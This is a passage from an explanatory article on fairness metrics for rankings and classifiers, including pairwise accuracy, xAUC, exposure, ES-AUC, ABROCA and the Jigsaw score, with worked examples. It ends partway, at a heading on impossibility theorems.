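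People also click on misleading headlines, so a system could equalise these accuracies by promoting clickbait. To prevent this, the definitions hold engagement constant. Engagement is what the user does after the click, such as time spent reading, a purchase or a rating. If $j$ is the clicked item, $j'$ the unclicked one and $z$ the engagement with $j$, inter-group fairness requires, at every level of $z$,

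$$\Pr(j \text{ above } j'\mid j\in a,\ j'\in b,\ z)=\Pr(j \text{ above } j'\mid j\in b,\ j'\in a,\ z).$$

Engagement with $j'$ does not appear because nobody knows what the user would have done after clicking it.

Ordinary click logs are a poor source of pairs. Users can click only on what the system shows them, and they click more on items near the top, so a system that ranks a group's items low will record few clicks on them. For a small share of queries, the team instead picked two retrieved candidates at random and showed them in positions two and three, in random order. If the user clicked one of them, the pair went into the dataset. This removes the effect of the old ranking. Items that are never retrieved still can't enter a pair, so it doesn't remove the effect of the retrieval stage, which the team assumes is fair.

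### The production test

The team then examined a sensitive group that makes up about 0.2% of the items in a large production system. It published only the advantage of other items (their accuracy divided by the group's, minus one), not the accuracies. The table gives this advantage for the production model and for a version retrained with a penalty on the inter-group difference.

| Pairs | Production model | Retrained model |
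|---|---|---|
| All | 8.3% | 2.5% |
| Intra-group | 14.9% | 16.7% |
| Inter-group | 35.6% | 2.6% |

For example, if the production model ranked the group's clicked items correctly in 60% of inter-group pairs, it would have ranked other clicked items correctly in 81%.

The overall advantage of 8.3% is smaller than both the intra-group and the inter-group advantage. An item outside the group is compared almost entirely with other outside items, so its overall accuracy is close to its intra-group accuracy. The published ratios imply that the model ranked items in the group more accurately against outside items than against each other, probably because items in this small group are similar and hard to put in order. When the team removed pairs of very similar items, the intra-group difference disappeared.

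Retraining nearly closed the inter-group gap, partly by lowering the accuracy for items outside the group. Overall engagement did not change in most of the live experiments, which is unsurprising for such a small group. On average, the production model had ranked the group's items above others about as often as users preferred them, but it had still ranked them too low for the users who wanted them. The retrained model ranked them higher than their click rate justified.

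### More groups and other labels

Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues (2019), in *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression*, also from Google, extended the definitions to any number of groups and any label that can be put in order, such as a click, a star rating or a crime rate. They write $A_{a>b}$ for the probability that a model ranks a pair correctly when the item with the higher label belongs to $a$ and the item with the lower label belongs to $b$. These values fill a pair matrix, and the paper defines several conditions on it:

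- **Pairwise equal opportunity** requires every cell to be equal. A weaker version covers only the cross-group cells.
- **Pairwise equal accuracy** requires the within-group cells to be equal.
- **Marginal equal opportunity** requires each group's row average, $A_{a>:}$, to be equal. The average covers all pairs in which the better item belongs to $a$.

The separate versions exist partly because labels differ in quality. Sports fans can judge sports videos and cooks can judge cooking shows, but few people can reliably say whether a sports video is better than a cooking show. When the cross-group labels are noisy, an analyst might test only the within-group cells. The row averages help when there are too few pairs to estimate each cell.

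**Pairwise statistical parity** does not use the labels. It requires that a random item from $a$ outscore a random item from $b$ with the same probability $\kappa$ for every ordered pair of different groups. If there are no ties, exchanging $a$ and $b$ turns $\kappa$ into $1-\kappa$, so $\kappa$ must be one half. The paper's example is a restaurant ranking for students who prefer cheap food. Statistical parity requires French restaurants to rank above Mexican ones half the time. Equal opportunity requires a cheap French restaurant to rank above an expensive Mexican one as often as a cheap Mexican restaurant ranks above an expensive French one. If most of the French restaurants are expensive, a ranking that serves the students well will fail statistical parity.

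In regression there are no queries, so the pairs come from the whole dataset. Narasimhan and colleagues predicted the undergraduate grades of 27,234 law students from admission test scores, family income and other variables. A model that minimised squared error had a gap of 0.30 between its two cross-group accuracies for women and men. This gap doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions. Squared error doesn't measure it, because squared error doesn't depend on how the students are ranked.

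### When these measures are AUCs

The cell $A_{a>b}$ is exactly the within-group AUC when $a=b$, and xAUC$(a,b)$ otherwise, if the labels are binary, all the items belong to one list, and both measures give ties the same credit. Narasimhan and colleagues use a strict inequality, which gives ties no credit. Under the same conditions, the row average $A_{a>:}$ is the pooled version of BNSP AUC that Vogel and colleagues use. Beutel's intra-group and inter-group accuracies also match if the analyst ignores engagement and counts unclicked candidates as negatives.

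With several lists, the measure averages comparisons made within each list. Suppose one user's positive and negative items score 0.9 and 0.8, and another user's score 0.3 and 0.2. Both lists are in the right order, so the pairwise accuracy is 1. An AUC over all four items is 0.75, because the second user's positive item scores below the first user's negative item, although the two are never in the same list. The definition gives every pair equal weight, but Narasimhan and colleagues computed the measures for each query in their experiments and then averaged over queries, which gives short lists more influence.

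If the labels have more than two values, the cell is a concordance index like xCI, without the complication of censoring.

### A list of five items

Suppose a recommender ranks five songs for a listener, who would rate them as follows.

| Position | Group | Listener's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 3 |
| 2 | A | 5 |
| 3 | B | 4 |
| 4 | A | 2 |
| 5 | B | 1 |

We first treat ratings of 4 and 5 as positive. The positive songs are in positions 2 and 3 and the negative songs are in positions 1, 4 and 5, which gives six positive-negative pairs. Both positive songs rank above A's negative song (position 4) and one of B's (position 5), but below B's other negative song (position 1). The within-group AUC is 1 for A and 0.5 for B. xAUC(A,B) is 0.5 and xAUC(B,A) is 1, so the xAUC gap is −0.5.

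Using the full ratings gives ten pairs:

| Better song from | Worse song from A | Worse song from B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 of 1 | 3 of 4 |
| **B** | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

The gap between the cross-group cells shrinks to 0.75 − 1 = −0.25 because the ratings add pairs that the binary labels left out, such as A's 5 against B's 4.

This list fails cross-group equal opportunity but satisfies marginal equal opportunity and statistical parity. Marginal equal opportunity holds because each row has four correct pairs out of five. Statistical parity holds because the song from A ranks higher in three of the six pairs with one song from each group.

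### Continuous attributes and ties

Age and income don't divide naturally into groups. Narasimhan and colleagues handle such attributes by splitting pairs according to whether the item that should rank higher has the higher or lower value of the attribute, then comparing the model's accuracy on the two sets. Using data on 1,994 American communities, they trained a model to rank high-crime communities above low-crime ones, with the share of Black residents as the protected attribute. The model had an AUC of 0.93, and its accuracy on the two sets differed by 0.18.

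Ferrara, Miyauchi and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Bubble Sort*, proposed a version of statistical parity for continuous attributes, which avoids splitting an attribute such as age into arbitrary bands. Continuous Pairwise Parity is $1-|\tau|$, where $\tau$ is Kendall's correlation, the share of pairs in which position and attribute increase together minus the share in which they go in opposite directions. A value of 1 is perfectly fair, and rankings by the original scores gave 0.98 on German credit data, 0.85 on law school data, 0.72 on COMPAS and 0.56 on the communities data. If no values tie, 0.56 means that 72% of pairs go in one direction and 28% in the other. Like all forms of statistical parity, the measure does not consider whether relevance explains the imbalance.

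The paper says that, for an attribute with two values, a score of 1 is equivalent to pairwise statistical parity. Lower scores can mislead because pairs from the same group are included in the denominator but count toward neither direction. If a minority makes up 10% of a long list and occupies all the bottom places, only 18% of pairs are cross-group, so the measure is about 0.82. This is close to the value for the law school data, even though no ranking could treat the minority worse.

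A ranking can also contain ties. Nigam, Springael and Sörensen (2026), in *A Post-Processing Approach to Fairness in Tie-Aware Rankings*, count a tied cross-group pair for neither group, which for statistical parity is equivalent to giving each group half. Exact parity is sometimes impossible without ties. For example, groups of three and five items form 15 cross-group pairs, which cannot be split equally. Tying one of these pairs makes an equal split possible. Their algorithm could meet every fairness threshold they tried on lists of up to about 100 items. However, websites usually have to show tied items in some order, and Nigam and colleagues warn that breaking ties arbitrarily can favour one group.

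Equal opportunity does not detect that kind of favouritism when items tie in relevance. In *Pairwise Fairness in Ranking as a Dissatisfaction Measure*, Fabris, Silvello and colleagues (2023) simulated rankings of 1,000 items, each either relevant or irrelevant. Every ranking put the relevant items first, but they varied how often group A ranked ahead of group B among equally relevant items. The usual pairwise error rates were zero even when one group always ranked ahead in these ties, because no item ranked below a less relevant one. The researchers suggest counting half an error whenever an item ranks below an equally relevant item from the other group.

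### The top and the bottom of the list

The main weakness of pairwise measures in search and recommendation is that they weight every pair equally, wherever it is in the list. In the correct order, the five songs have ratings 5 (A), 4 (B), 3 (B), 2 (A) and 1 (B). Swapping the top two makes one of the four pairs in the cell $A_{A>B}$ wrong, and so does swapping the bottom two, so the matrix is the same in both cases. But the first swap moves A's song out of first place, while the second affects two songs that the listener may never scroll down to see.

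Beutel and colleagues prove that if their overall pairwise condition holds, clicked items from both groups have the same average position, at least when lists have equal length. Users may still see one group's items more often than the other's. For example, items always in position 10 have the same average position as items that are in position 1 half the time and position 19 the other half.

Exposure measures address this by weighting each position by the chance that a user looks at it. A group's exposure is the total weight of its items' positions, which an analyst compares with the group's share of the items or relevance. Fabris and colleagues use the same weights in a pairwise measure called DIPS (dissatisfaction induced by pairwise swaps). When an item ranks below a less relevant item from the other group, the error counts in proportion to the visibility of the less relevant item. The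 idea is that producers resent being ranked below a less relevant competitor more when that competitor is more visible. If visibility halves with each position, DIPS for group A is 0.22 after the swap at the top of the song list and 0.03 after the swap at the bottom.

They tested this on 1,000 simulated items, half from each group, with group A more relevant on average. Moving B's 20 best items to the top of the ranking raised DIPS above 0.5, but an unweighted pairwise measure stayed far below 0.1. Each promoted item now ranked above roughly 300 A items that were more relevant, which made about 6,000 errors among 250,000 cross-group pairs. Users who look only at the first 20 results would see no items from A.

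DIPS and exposure can also give different results. In a list of startup founders ranked by the money they had raised, nine in ten were men. Requiring women to hold at least half of the top places gave them much more exposure, but DIPS stayed well below 0.1. The women who moved up had raised more than most of the men, so few men ranked below someone with less funding.

They also criticise the denominators of pairwise accuracy. Suppose the correct order of items, labelled by group, is A, B, A, A, and a system swaps the first and third items. The groups still occupy the same positions, and there is one cross-group error against each group. But A should beat B in only one pair, while B should beat A in two, so the error rates are 100% for A and 50% for B. Dividing both counts by all three cross-group pairs gives one third for each group. The right denominator depends on whether the concern is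 the risk to a deserving item or the total harm to a group, as in the COMPAS dispute.

Equal weights have an advantage when the protected group is small. In *Measuring Group Advantage*, Kuhlman, Gerych and Rundensteiner (2021) compared pairwise statistical parity with measures of exposure and of a group's share of the top places. They prove that all of these reach their best value together if a group's chance of holding a position changes steadily down the list. Without that condition, they can disagree. For example, the order A, B, B, A has perfect pairwise parity, but if visibility is one divided by the position, A's items get 50% more exposure on average. When the researchers put a minority of 20% entirely at the bottom, only the pairwise measure gave its maximum unfairness score, while most of the others gave about half of theirs. They recommend the pairwise measure for audits, especially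 when the protected group is small.

Pairwise measures also need more data. Raj and Ekstrand (2020), in *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics*, applied measures of both kinds to book recommendations and academic search. For each book a reader had rated, they had to score 10,000 books the reader had not rated and treat them as negative cases, although the reader might have liked some of them. They could not calculate the pairwise measures for academic search because they had only the ranked lists that research teams had submitted, without scores for the other documents. The measures they could calculate often ranked the same systems differently, and those that agreed on one dataset often disagreed on another. To compare exposure with relevance over many rankings, they recommend expected exposure loss, which works with more than two groups and with items that belong partly to several groups.

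## Single numbers that combine accuracy and fairness

A team choosing among dozens of candidate models would take too long to read a pair matrix for each. Researchers in education, content moderation and medical imaging have proposed single numbers for comparing models. All of them use AUCs or ROC curves computed by group, but they can rank the same models differently.

### The AUC gap and worst-group AUC

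The AUC gap is the largest within-group AUC minus the smallest, and worst-group AUC is simply the smallest:

$$\text{AUC gap}=\max_g \mathrm{AUC}_g-\min_g \mathrm{AUC}_g,\qquad \text{worst-group AUC}=\min_g \mathrm{AUC}_g.$$

*Towards a Consistent Measure of Model Bias* (Lee, Brooks and colleagues, 2023) recommended the AUC gap to teams building software to raise maths achievement in low-income American middle schools. The AUC gap works for any number of groups, including overlapping ones, and doesn't require choosing which prediction is favourable. *MEDFAIR* (2022), a benchmark for medical imaging, uses the AUC gap to test whether a model works equally well for every group, and worst-group AUC to test how well it works for the group it serves worst.

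*FairEnc* (Elhabebe, El-Baz and Liu, 2026) reports the figures needed to calculate both. It compares models that detect glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, from images of the retina. CLIP is a general model that matches images with text, and the other three are versions of it trained to reduce differences between groups. The AUCs are averages over three runs, and the last column shows a measure discussed below.

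| Model | Overall AUC | Asian | Black | White | AUC gap | Equity-scaled AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.6842 | 0.7337 | 0.7017 | 0.6704 | 0.0633 | 0.6258 |
| FairCLIP | 0.6647 | 0.7040 | 0.6951 | 0.6460 | 0.0580 | 0.6108 |
| FairMoE | 0.6715 | 0.7035 | 0.6938 | 0.6586 | 0.0449 | 0.6295 |
| FairEnc | 0.7398 | 0.7665 | 0.7463 | 0.7337 | 0.0328 | 0.6981 |

For CLIP, the AUC gap is 0.7337 − 0.6704 = 0.0633. FairCLIP and FairMoE have smaller gaps but lower AUC than CLIP for all three groups. Their gaps shrank because AUC fell further for Asian patients than for White patients. Worst-group AUC is higher for CLIP (0.6704) than for FairMoE (0.6586) or FairCLIP (0.6460). FairEnc has the smallest gap and the highest worst-group AUC of the four models.

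A model that is equally poor for every group has an AUC gap of zero. *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Franco, Mahlow and colleagues, 2026) guards against this in its audit of skin-lesion and chest X-ray classifiers. It accepts a fairness method only if the method reduces the gap and keeps overall performance within a preset margin of the same model's performance without the method. Several of the configurations with the smallest gaps failed this test. One was a simulated quantum neural network for skin lesions, trained so that its internal features would carry little information about skin type. Its gap shrank, but it also became worse at telling malignant lesions from benign ones.

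Worst-group AUC can also mislead, because it depends only on the lowest group AUC. A model with group AUCs of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70 has a lower worst-group AUC than one with 0.71 for every group, so choosing by this measure would make two groups much worse off to gain 0.01 for the third.

Neither figure includes any cross-group pairs, so for the eight emergency patients the AUC gap is 0 and the worst-group AUC is 1.

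### The Jigsaw competition score

In 2019 Jigsaw ran a public competition, Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification, on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests. According to Jigsaw's slides for the Data Council conference, the dataset had 2 million comments and more than 3,000 teams competed. To rank entries by a single number, Jigsaw combined overall AUC with the subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUCs for nine identities: male, female, gay or lesbian, Christian, Jewish, Muslim, Black, White, and people with a mental illness.

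The score first reduces each kind of AUC to one value with a power mean across the $n$ identities,

$$M(m_1,\dots,m_n)=\Big(\frac1n\sum_{g=1}^{n} m_g^{-5}\Big)^{-1/5},$$

and then averages four terms:

$$\text{Score}=\tfrac14\,\mathrm{AUC}+\tfrac14\,M(\text{Subgroup})+\tfrac14\,M(\text{BPSN})+\tfrac14\,M(\text{BNSP}).$$

The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) gives the four weights as 0.25 each, and *MAFIA* (Jain, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) gives the exponent as −5.

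Raising a number below 1 to the power −5 makes it large, and the smaller the number, the larger the result. The seven BPSN AUCs listed earlier for the first version of Perspective show the effect:

| Word | BPSN AUC | BPSN AUC to the power −5 |
|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 68.0 |
| gay | 0.57 | 16.6 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 7.4 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 1.4 |
| bisexual | 0.97 | 1.2 |
| black | 0.99 | 1.1 |
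| straight | 1.00 | 1.0 |

The right-hand column averages 13.8, so the power mean is 13.8 to the power −1/5, or 0.59, compared with an ordinary mean of 0.79 for the seven AUCs. "Homosexual" alone accounts for 70% of the column's total. Improving its AUC from 0.43 to 0.53 would raise the power mean from 0.59 to 0.67, while improving "transgender" from 0.93 to 1 would raise it by less than 0.001. To improve their scores, competitors therefore had to work on the groups the model handled worst. For the later version of Perspective, whose lowest BPSN AUC among these words was 0.84, the power mean is 0.95 and the ordinary mean is 0.96.

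The power mean gives the worst group a lot of weight, but the final score can still be high when a model fails on one group. Suppose that a model has an AUC of 0.95 everywhere except within one of the nine identities, where it separates toxic comments from harmless ones no better than chance, giving a subgroup AUC of 0.5. This can happen if all the comments about that group get middling scores, above other harmless comments and below other toxic ones. The power mean of the subgroup AUCs is then 0.73, and the final score is (0.95 + 0.73 + 0.95 + 0.95)/4, or about 0.90.

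A low score is also ambiguous, because it can result from bias or from poor overall performance. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) uses the Jigsaw score to test whether quantization makes language models less fair. Quantization stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.741 at full precision and between 0.734 and 0.741 in five quantized versions. Gemma-7B scored 0.490 at full precision and between 0.417 and 0.548 when quantized.

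The final score is a quarter overall AUC and three quarters bias AUCs, so the published figures imply that Gemma's overall AUC at full precision was about 0.5, the same as guessing. Since the model could not detect toxicity, we can learn little about fairness from changes in its score. A low score is a good indicator of unintended bias, as the survey calls it, only if the overall AUC is high.

### Equity-scaled AUC

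Medical imaging researchers often use equity-scaled AUC, or ES-AUC. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Harvard Glaucoma Fairness*, proposed it along with a dataset of eye scans from 3,300 people, which has equal numbers of Asian, Black and White patients. They were dissatisfied with fairness measures such as the difference between groups in the share of patients flagged as ill, because a model can do perfectly on these and still be inaccurate for everybody. Their alternative divides overall AUC by one plus the total distance between the overall AUC and each group's AUC:

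$$\text{ES-AUC}=\frac{\mathrm{AUC}}{1+\sum_g|\mathrm{AUC}-\mathrm{AUC}_g|}.$$

ES-AUC equals the overall AUC when every group's AUC matches it, and is lower otherwise. These are four of the ten methods that Luo's team compared, with AUCs averaged over five runs:

| Method | Overall AUC | Asian | Black | White | ES-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No normalization | 0.8497 | 0.8800 | 0.7946 | 0.8628 | 0.7736 |
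| FIN | 0.8612 | 0.8802 | 0.8215 | 0.8626 | 0.8100 |
| L-BN | 0.8492 | 0.8674 | 0.8122 | 0.8578 | 0.7984 |
| FSCL+ with FIN | 0.8640 | 0.8839 | 0.8117 | 0.8896 | 0.7869 |

Fair identity normalization (FIN), the team's own method, rescales a neural network's features separately for each group. Without FIN, the three distances are 0.0303, 0.0551 and 0.0131, so ES-AUC is 0.8497 / 1.0985 = 0.7735, which matches the published value apart from rounding. Most of FIN's improvement comes from Black patients, whose AUC rose by 0.027, while the other two groups' AUCs hardly changed.

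ES-AUC can fall when a model gets better for some patients. For example, FSCL+ with FIN, which adds FIN normalization to an earlier fairness method, has a higher AUC than L-BN, a different kind of normalization, by 0.017 for Asian patients and 0.032 for White patients. The two models' AUCs for Black patients are almost identical, yet the ES-AUC of FSCL+ with FIN is 0.012 lower. A hospital that chose by ES-AUC would therefore pick L-BN, which is worse for two of the three groups and almost no better for the third.

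In the *FairEnc* results, FairMoE has a slightly higher ES-AUC than CLIP (0.6295 against 0.6258), although its AUC is lower for every group. This difference in ES-AUC is well within the variation between runs. If we calculate ES-AUC from the average AUCs instead of averaging each run's ES-AUC, CLIP has the higher score (0.633 against 0.629). The two calculations differ because a group may be above the overall AUC in one run and below it in another, and these deviations cancel only if the AUCs are averaged first.

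Two other problems arise because cross-group pairs affect ES-AUC only through overall AUC. The first is that ES-AUC can fall when a model gets better at ranking people from different groups against each other. Suppose two groups both have a within-group AUC of 0.70 and the overall AUC is also 0.70, so ES-AUC is 0.70. If the model then ranks cross-group pairs more accurately and the overall AUC rises to 0.80, each group's AUC is 0.10 below the overall AUC, and ES-AUC drops to 0.80 / 1.2 ≈ 0.67.

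The second is that the formula can report a disparity between groups whose within-group AUCs are equal. The eight emergency patients have an overall AUC of 0.9375 and two within-group AUCs of 1, which gives an ES-AUC of 0.9375 / 1.125 = 0.83. The penalty reflects a real cross-group error, but the ES-AUC doesn't identify that as the cause, and an analyst would naturally look for a difference between the within-group AUCs.

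ES-AUC can also rank methods differently from measures that apply a cutoff. Of the ten methods Luo's team tested for racial fairness, FIN had the best ES-AUC but the largest differences between groups in the share of patients flagged and in error rates. Elhabebe and colleagues found a similar conflict on a new dataset of 1,158 retinal photographs from Egypt. Several competing models beat FairEnc on AUC, ES-AUC and worst-group AUC, but FairEnc had the smallest differences between men and women and between age groups at a cutoff.

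Papers use the same name for different formulas. *Fair Distillation* (2024) divides the sum of the distances by the number of groups, and *FairMedFM* (2024) replaces the sum with the standard deviation of the group AUCs. For Luo's model without normalization, the original formula gives 0.774, the averaged version 0.823 and the standard-deviation version about 0.82. Both alternative values are higher than FIN's 0.810 under the original formula, so someone comparing figures from different papers could conclude that the model without normalization was fairer. The original formula also adds a term for every group, so the value for six age bands is lower than the value for two sexes even when the typical distance is the same.

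### ABROCA

Two groups can have the same AUC and differently shaped ROC curves. The absolute between-ROC area, or ABROCA, measures how far apart the curves are. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) credits it to a 2019 paper by Josh Gardner and colleagues, who developed it for models that make predictions about students. *Evaluation of group fairness measures in student performance prediction problems* (2022) gives the formula

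$$\mathrm{ABROCA}=\int_0^1\big|\mathrm{ROC}_A(t)-\mathrm{ROC}_B(t)\big|\,dt,$$

where $\mathrm{ROC}_A(t)$ is group A's true positive rate at the cutoff that gives A a false positive rate of $t$. Without the absolute value, the integral would just be the difference between the two AUCs, because stretches where A's curve is higher would cancel stretches where B's is. ABROCA is therefore never smaller than the difference between the AUCs, and the two are equal if the curves don't cross.

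To see what it adds, suppose a college uses a score to predict which students will drop out, so future dropouts are the positive cases. In group A, half of the future dropouts score higher than everyone else in the group, and the other half are mixed evenly among the students who will stay. In group B, half of the students who will stay score lower than everyone else in the group, and the other half are mixed evenly among the future dropouts. A's ROC curve starts at a true positive rate of 0.5 and rises in a straight line to 1. B's starts at 0, reaches 1 at a false positive rate of 0.5, and stays there.

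| False positive rate | True positive rate, A | True positive rate, B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 1 |

Both areas are 0.75, so the AUC gap is 0. The curves cross at a false positive rate of one third. A's curve is higher to the left of that point and B's is higher to the right, each by an area of 1/12, so ABROCA is 1/6, or 0.167. If the college can contact only a few of the students who will stay, it will find over half of A's future dropouts and few of B's. If it can contact half of the students who will stay, it will find all of B's future dropouts and three quarters of A's.

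ABROCA does not show which of these situations applies, because it has no sign and gives equal weight to every false positive rate, including those the college would never accept. The groups' true positive rates differ by at least 35 percentage points at false positive rates below 0.1, far more than an ABROCA of 0.167 suggests, but they are equal at a false positive rate of one third.

ABROCA also compares the groups at equal false positive rates, which usually requires a different cutoff for each group. Adding 10 points to every score in group B does not change either group's ROC curve, so ABROCA stays the same. With a single cutoff, however, the college could then contact everyone in B and nobody in A.

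ABROCA is used mostly in education research. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) describes studies that used it to compare grade-prediction models between universities, to look for gender differences in software that classifies forum posts, and to track fairness as student data changed over time. ABROCA compares two curves, so analysts with more than two groups need a reference group. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of models that predict how students will answer practice questions, compares each group with the largest one and also reports every group's AUC. Because ABROCA can't be negative, chance differences between the curves push it above zero, so the audit tests each value for significance. According to *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2024), ABROCA approaches the difference between the AUCs when samples are large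 and the AUCs are far apart, because the curves then rarely cross by chance.

### Two scores that only one measure separates

Among these figures, only the Jigsaw score contains separate terms for cross-group pairs. Consider two scores for eight new people, with two positive and two negative cases in each group:

| Score | A positive | A negative | B positive | B negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 3, 7 | 1, 5 | 4, 8 | 2, 6 |
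| Tilted | 3, 6 | 1, 4 | 5, 8 | 2, 7 |

Each score misranks four of the 16 pairs. The balanced score makes one error in each cell of the pair matrix. The tilted score makes one error within each group, two when A's positive cases are compared with B's negative cases, and none when B's positive cases are compared with A's negative cases.

| Measure | Balanced | Tilted |
|---|---|---|
| xAUC(A,B) | 0.75 | 0.50 |
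| xAUC(B,A) | 0.75 | 1 |
| Overall AUC | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| AUC gap | 0 | 0 |
| Worst-group AUC | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| ES-AUC | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| ABROCA | 0 | 0 |
| Jigsaw score | 0.75 | 0.66 |

Under the tilted score, the BNSP AUCs are 0.5 for A and 1 for B, and the BPSN AUCs are 1 for A and 0.5 for B. The power mean of 0.5 and 1 is 0.57, so the Jigsaw score is (0.75 + 0.75 + 0.57 + 0.57)/4 = 0.66. The exponent matters here because an ordinary mean would give 0.75 for both the BNSP and BPSN terms and hide the tilt completely. The Jigsaw score still doesn't show which group the errors hurt, because swapping the two groups leaves it at 0.66.

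### A review of 62 fairness metrics

*Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2025; journal version in *The Lancet Digital Health*, 2026) reviews the fairness metrics proposed or used for clinical prediction models. The reviewers screened 820 records and found 62 metrics in 41 studies. Only 18 came from work specific to healthcare, and 33 depended on a cutoff, often one with no clinical rationale. The reviewers prefer metrics that use the predicted probabilities directly.

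To judge how well a model ranks patients, the review recommends comparing AUC between groups. It advises against ES-AUC, xAUC and several other extensions of AUC, which it says lack a clear motivation, enough detail about how to calculate them, or thorough clinical validation. The problems above support its advice against ES-AUC, but the case against xAUC is weaker. xAUC is precisely defined, and the comparison the review recommends can't distinguish the balanced and tilted scores, because their within-group AUCs are identical. However, the review is right that few people have tested whether closing an xAUC gap helps patients.

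In their review, Matos and colleagues also question whether equality between groups should be the goal. AUCs of 0.90 and 0.80 differ by the same amount as AUCs of 0.70 and 0.60, but the clinical consequences may be very different. They would rather set a minimum acceptable performance for every group, based on clinical needs and known health inequalities. Worst-group AUC comes closest to this among the single numbers, provided someone decides what value is good enough.

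Subgroup net benefit was the only metric found to measure clinical usefulness directly. It counts the patients a model correctly flags in each group and subtracts those it flags wrongly, weighted by how much harm an unnecessary treatment does.

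## Why the fairness conditions conflict with accuracy, with calibration and with one another

When base rates differ, a score that gives everyone their true probability of the outcome can have a large xAUC gap, as a reviewer of Kallus and Zhou's paper pointed out. Closing the gap usually lowers overall AUC and breaks group calibration.

### One test and two base rates

Suppose a college chooses applicants for a training course from two groups of equal size. Half of group A and a fifth of group B would complete the course, and these applicants are the positive cases. Every applicant takes an entrance test. In both groups, scores are normally distributed with a mean of 1 for applicants who would complete the course and 0 for those who would not, with a standard deviation of 1 in each case. The test therefore separates the two kinds of applicant equally well in both groups.

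To turn a test result $x$ into a probability, the college starts with the group's odds of completing the course and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common that result is among positive cases than among negative cases. For these two normal curves the ratio is $e^{x-1/2}$. If $\pi$ is the group's base rate, then

$$\text{log odds}=\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}+x-\tfrac12.$$

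The first term is 0 for A and log(0.2/0.8) = −1.386 for B. An applicant with a result of 0.5 therefore has a 50% probability if they are from A and 20% if they are from B. An applicant from B would need a result of 1.886 to reach 50%. Ranking everyone by probability gives the same order as subtracting 1.386 from every B applicant's result and ranking everyone by the adjusted results.

This score is calibrated in each group, because it is the true probability given the test and the group. It also has the highest AUC the college can get from this information. For two applicants with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the chance that the first is a positive case and the second a negative case is $p(1-q)$, and the chance of the reverse is $q(1-p)$. The first product is larger exactly when $p>q$, so ranking the applicant with the higher probability first is more likely to put a positive case above a negative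 one than the reverse.

After the deduction, A's positive and negative cases have means of 1 and 0, and B's have means of −0.386 and −1.386. Kallus and Zhou's formula for normal scores then gives each cell of the pair matrix. The standard deviation of the difference between two scores is √2, so each cell is Φ of the difference in means divided by √2:

| Positive case from | Negative case from A | Negative case from B |
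|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | Φ(1/√2) = 0.760 | Φ(2.386/√2) = 0.954 |
| **Group B** | Φ(−0.386/√2) = 0.392 | Φ(1/√2) = 0.760 |

The within-group AUCs are equal, but the xAUC gap is 0.562. When an applicant from B who would complete the course is paired with an applicant from A who would not, the applicant from B ranks lower 61% of the time.

A supplies 5/7 of the positive cases and 5/13 of the negative cases. Comparisons of A's positive cases with B's negative cases have a weight of 40/91, and the reverse comparisons have a weight of 10/91. The two within-group cells have weights of 25/91 and 16/91. The overall AUC is

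$$\frac{25(0.760)+40(0.954)+10(0.392)+16(0.760)}{91}=0.805.$$

The overall AUC is higher than either within-group AUC because the cell with the highest error rate has the smallest weight and the cell with the lowest error rate has the largest.

### What closing the gap costs

The simplest way to close the gap is to drop the deduction and rank everyone by test result. This makes the AUC 0.760 in all four cells and lowers the overall AUC by 0.045, also to 0.760.

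Group calibration also fails. Across both groups, 35% of applicants would complete the course, and a college that ignored group membership would use this as its base rate. It would then assign a 50% probability of completion to everyone with a result of 1.119, although 65% of the applicants from A with that result and 32% of those from B would complete the course.

The college could also choose a smaller deduction, or add points to B's results instead. The last row of this table shows the effect of adding just enough points to satisfy pairwise statistical parity, under which a random applicant from A outranks a random applicant from B half the time.

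| Change to B's test results | xAUC(A,B) | xAUC(B,A) | Gap | Overall AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduct 1.386 (calibrated) | 0.954 | 0.392 | +0.562 | 0.805 |
| Deduct 0.693 | 0.884 | 0.586 | +0.298 | 0.796 |
| No change | 0.760 | 0.760 | 0 | 0.760 |
| Add 0.307 (statistical parity) | 0.688 | 0.822 | −0.134 | 0.735 |

Halving the deduction removes nearly half of the gap and lowers AUC by only 0.009, about a fifth of the loss from closing the gap completely. Small departures from the best ranking have little effect on AUC because they reverse only pairs with nearly equal probabilities.

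The last two rows show that fairness conditions also conflict with one another. Without a deduction, an applicant from A still outranks one from B 57.8% of the time, because a larger share of A's applicants are positive cases. The excess over 50% is the difference in base rates times the amount by which AUC exceeds 0.5, or 0.3 × 0.26. It disappears only if the base rates are equal or the test ranks no better than chance. Adding points to B's scores removes it but creates an xAUC gap in B's favour.

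Suppose 500 people from group A and 500 from group B apply for the course, which has 100 places. Of these applicants, 250 from A and 100 from B would complete it.

| Ranking by | Places for A | Places for B | Completers admitted, A | Completers admitted, B | Total completers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 96 | 4 | 79 of 250 | 3 of 100 | 82 |
| Test result | 63 | 37 | 54 of 250 | 22 of 100 | 76 |

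Ranking by test result gives the college six fewer completions, but in both groups, people who would complete the course have a 22% chance of a place, instead of 32% in A and 3% in B.

A better test would reduce the need for this choice, because the group's base rate affects the calibrated score less when the college knows more about each applicant. If the test separated positive from negative cases by two standard deviations instead of one, the calibrated score would have an overall AUC of 0.93 and an xAUC gap of only 0.149.

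### The impossibility theorems

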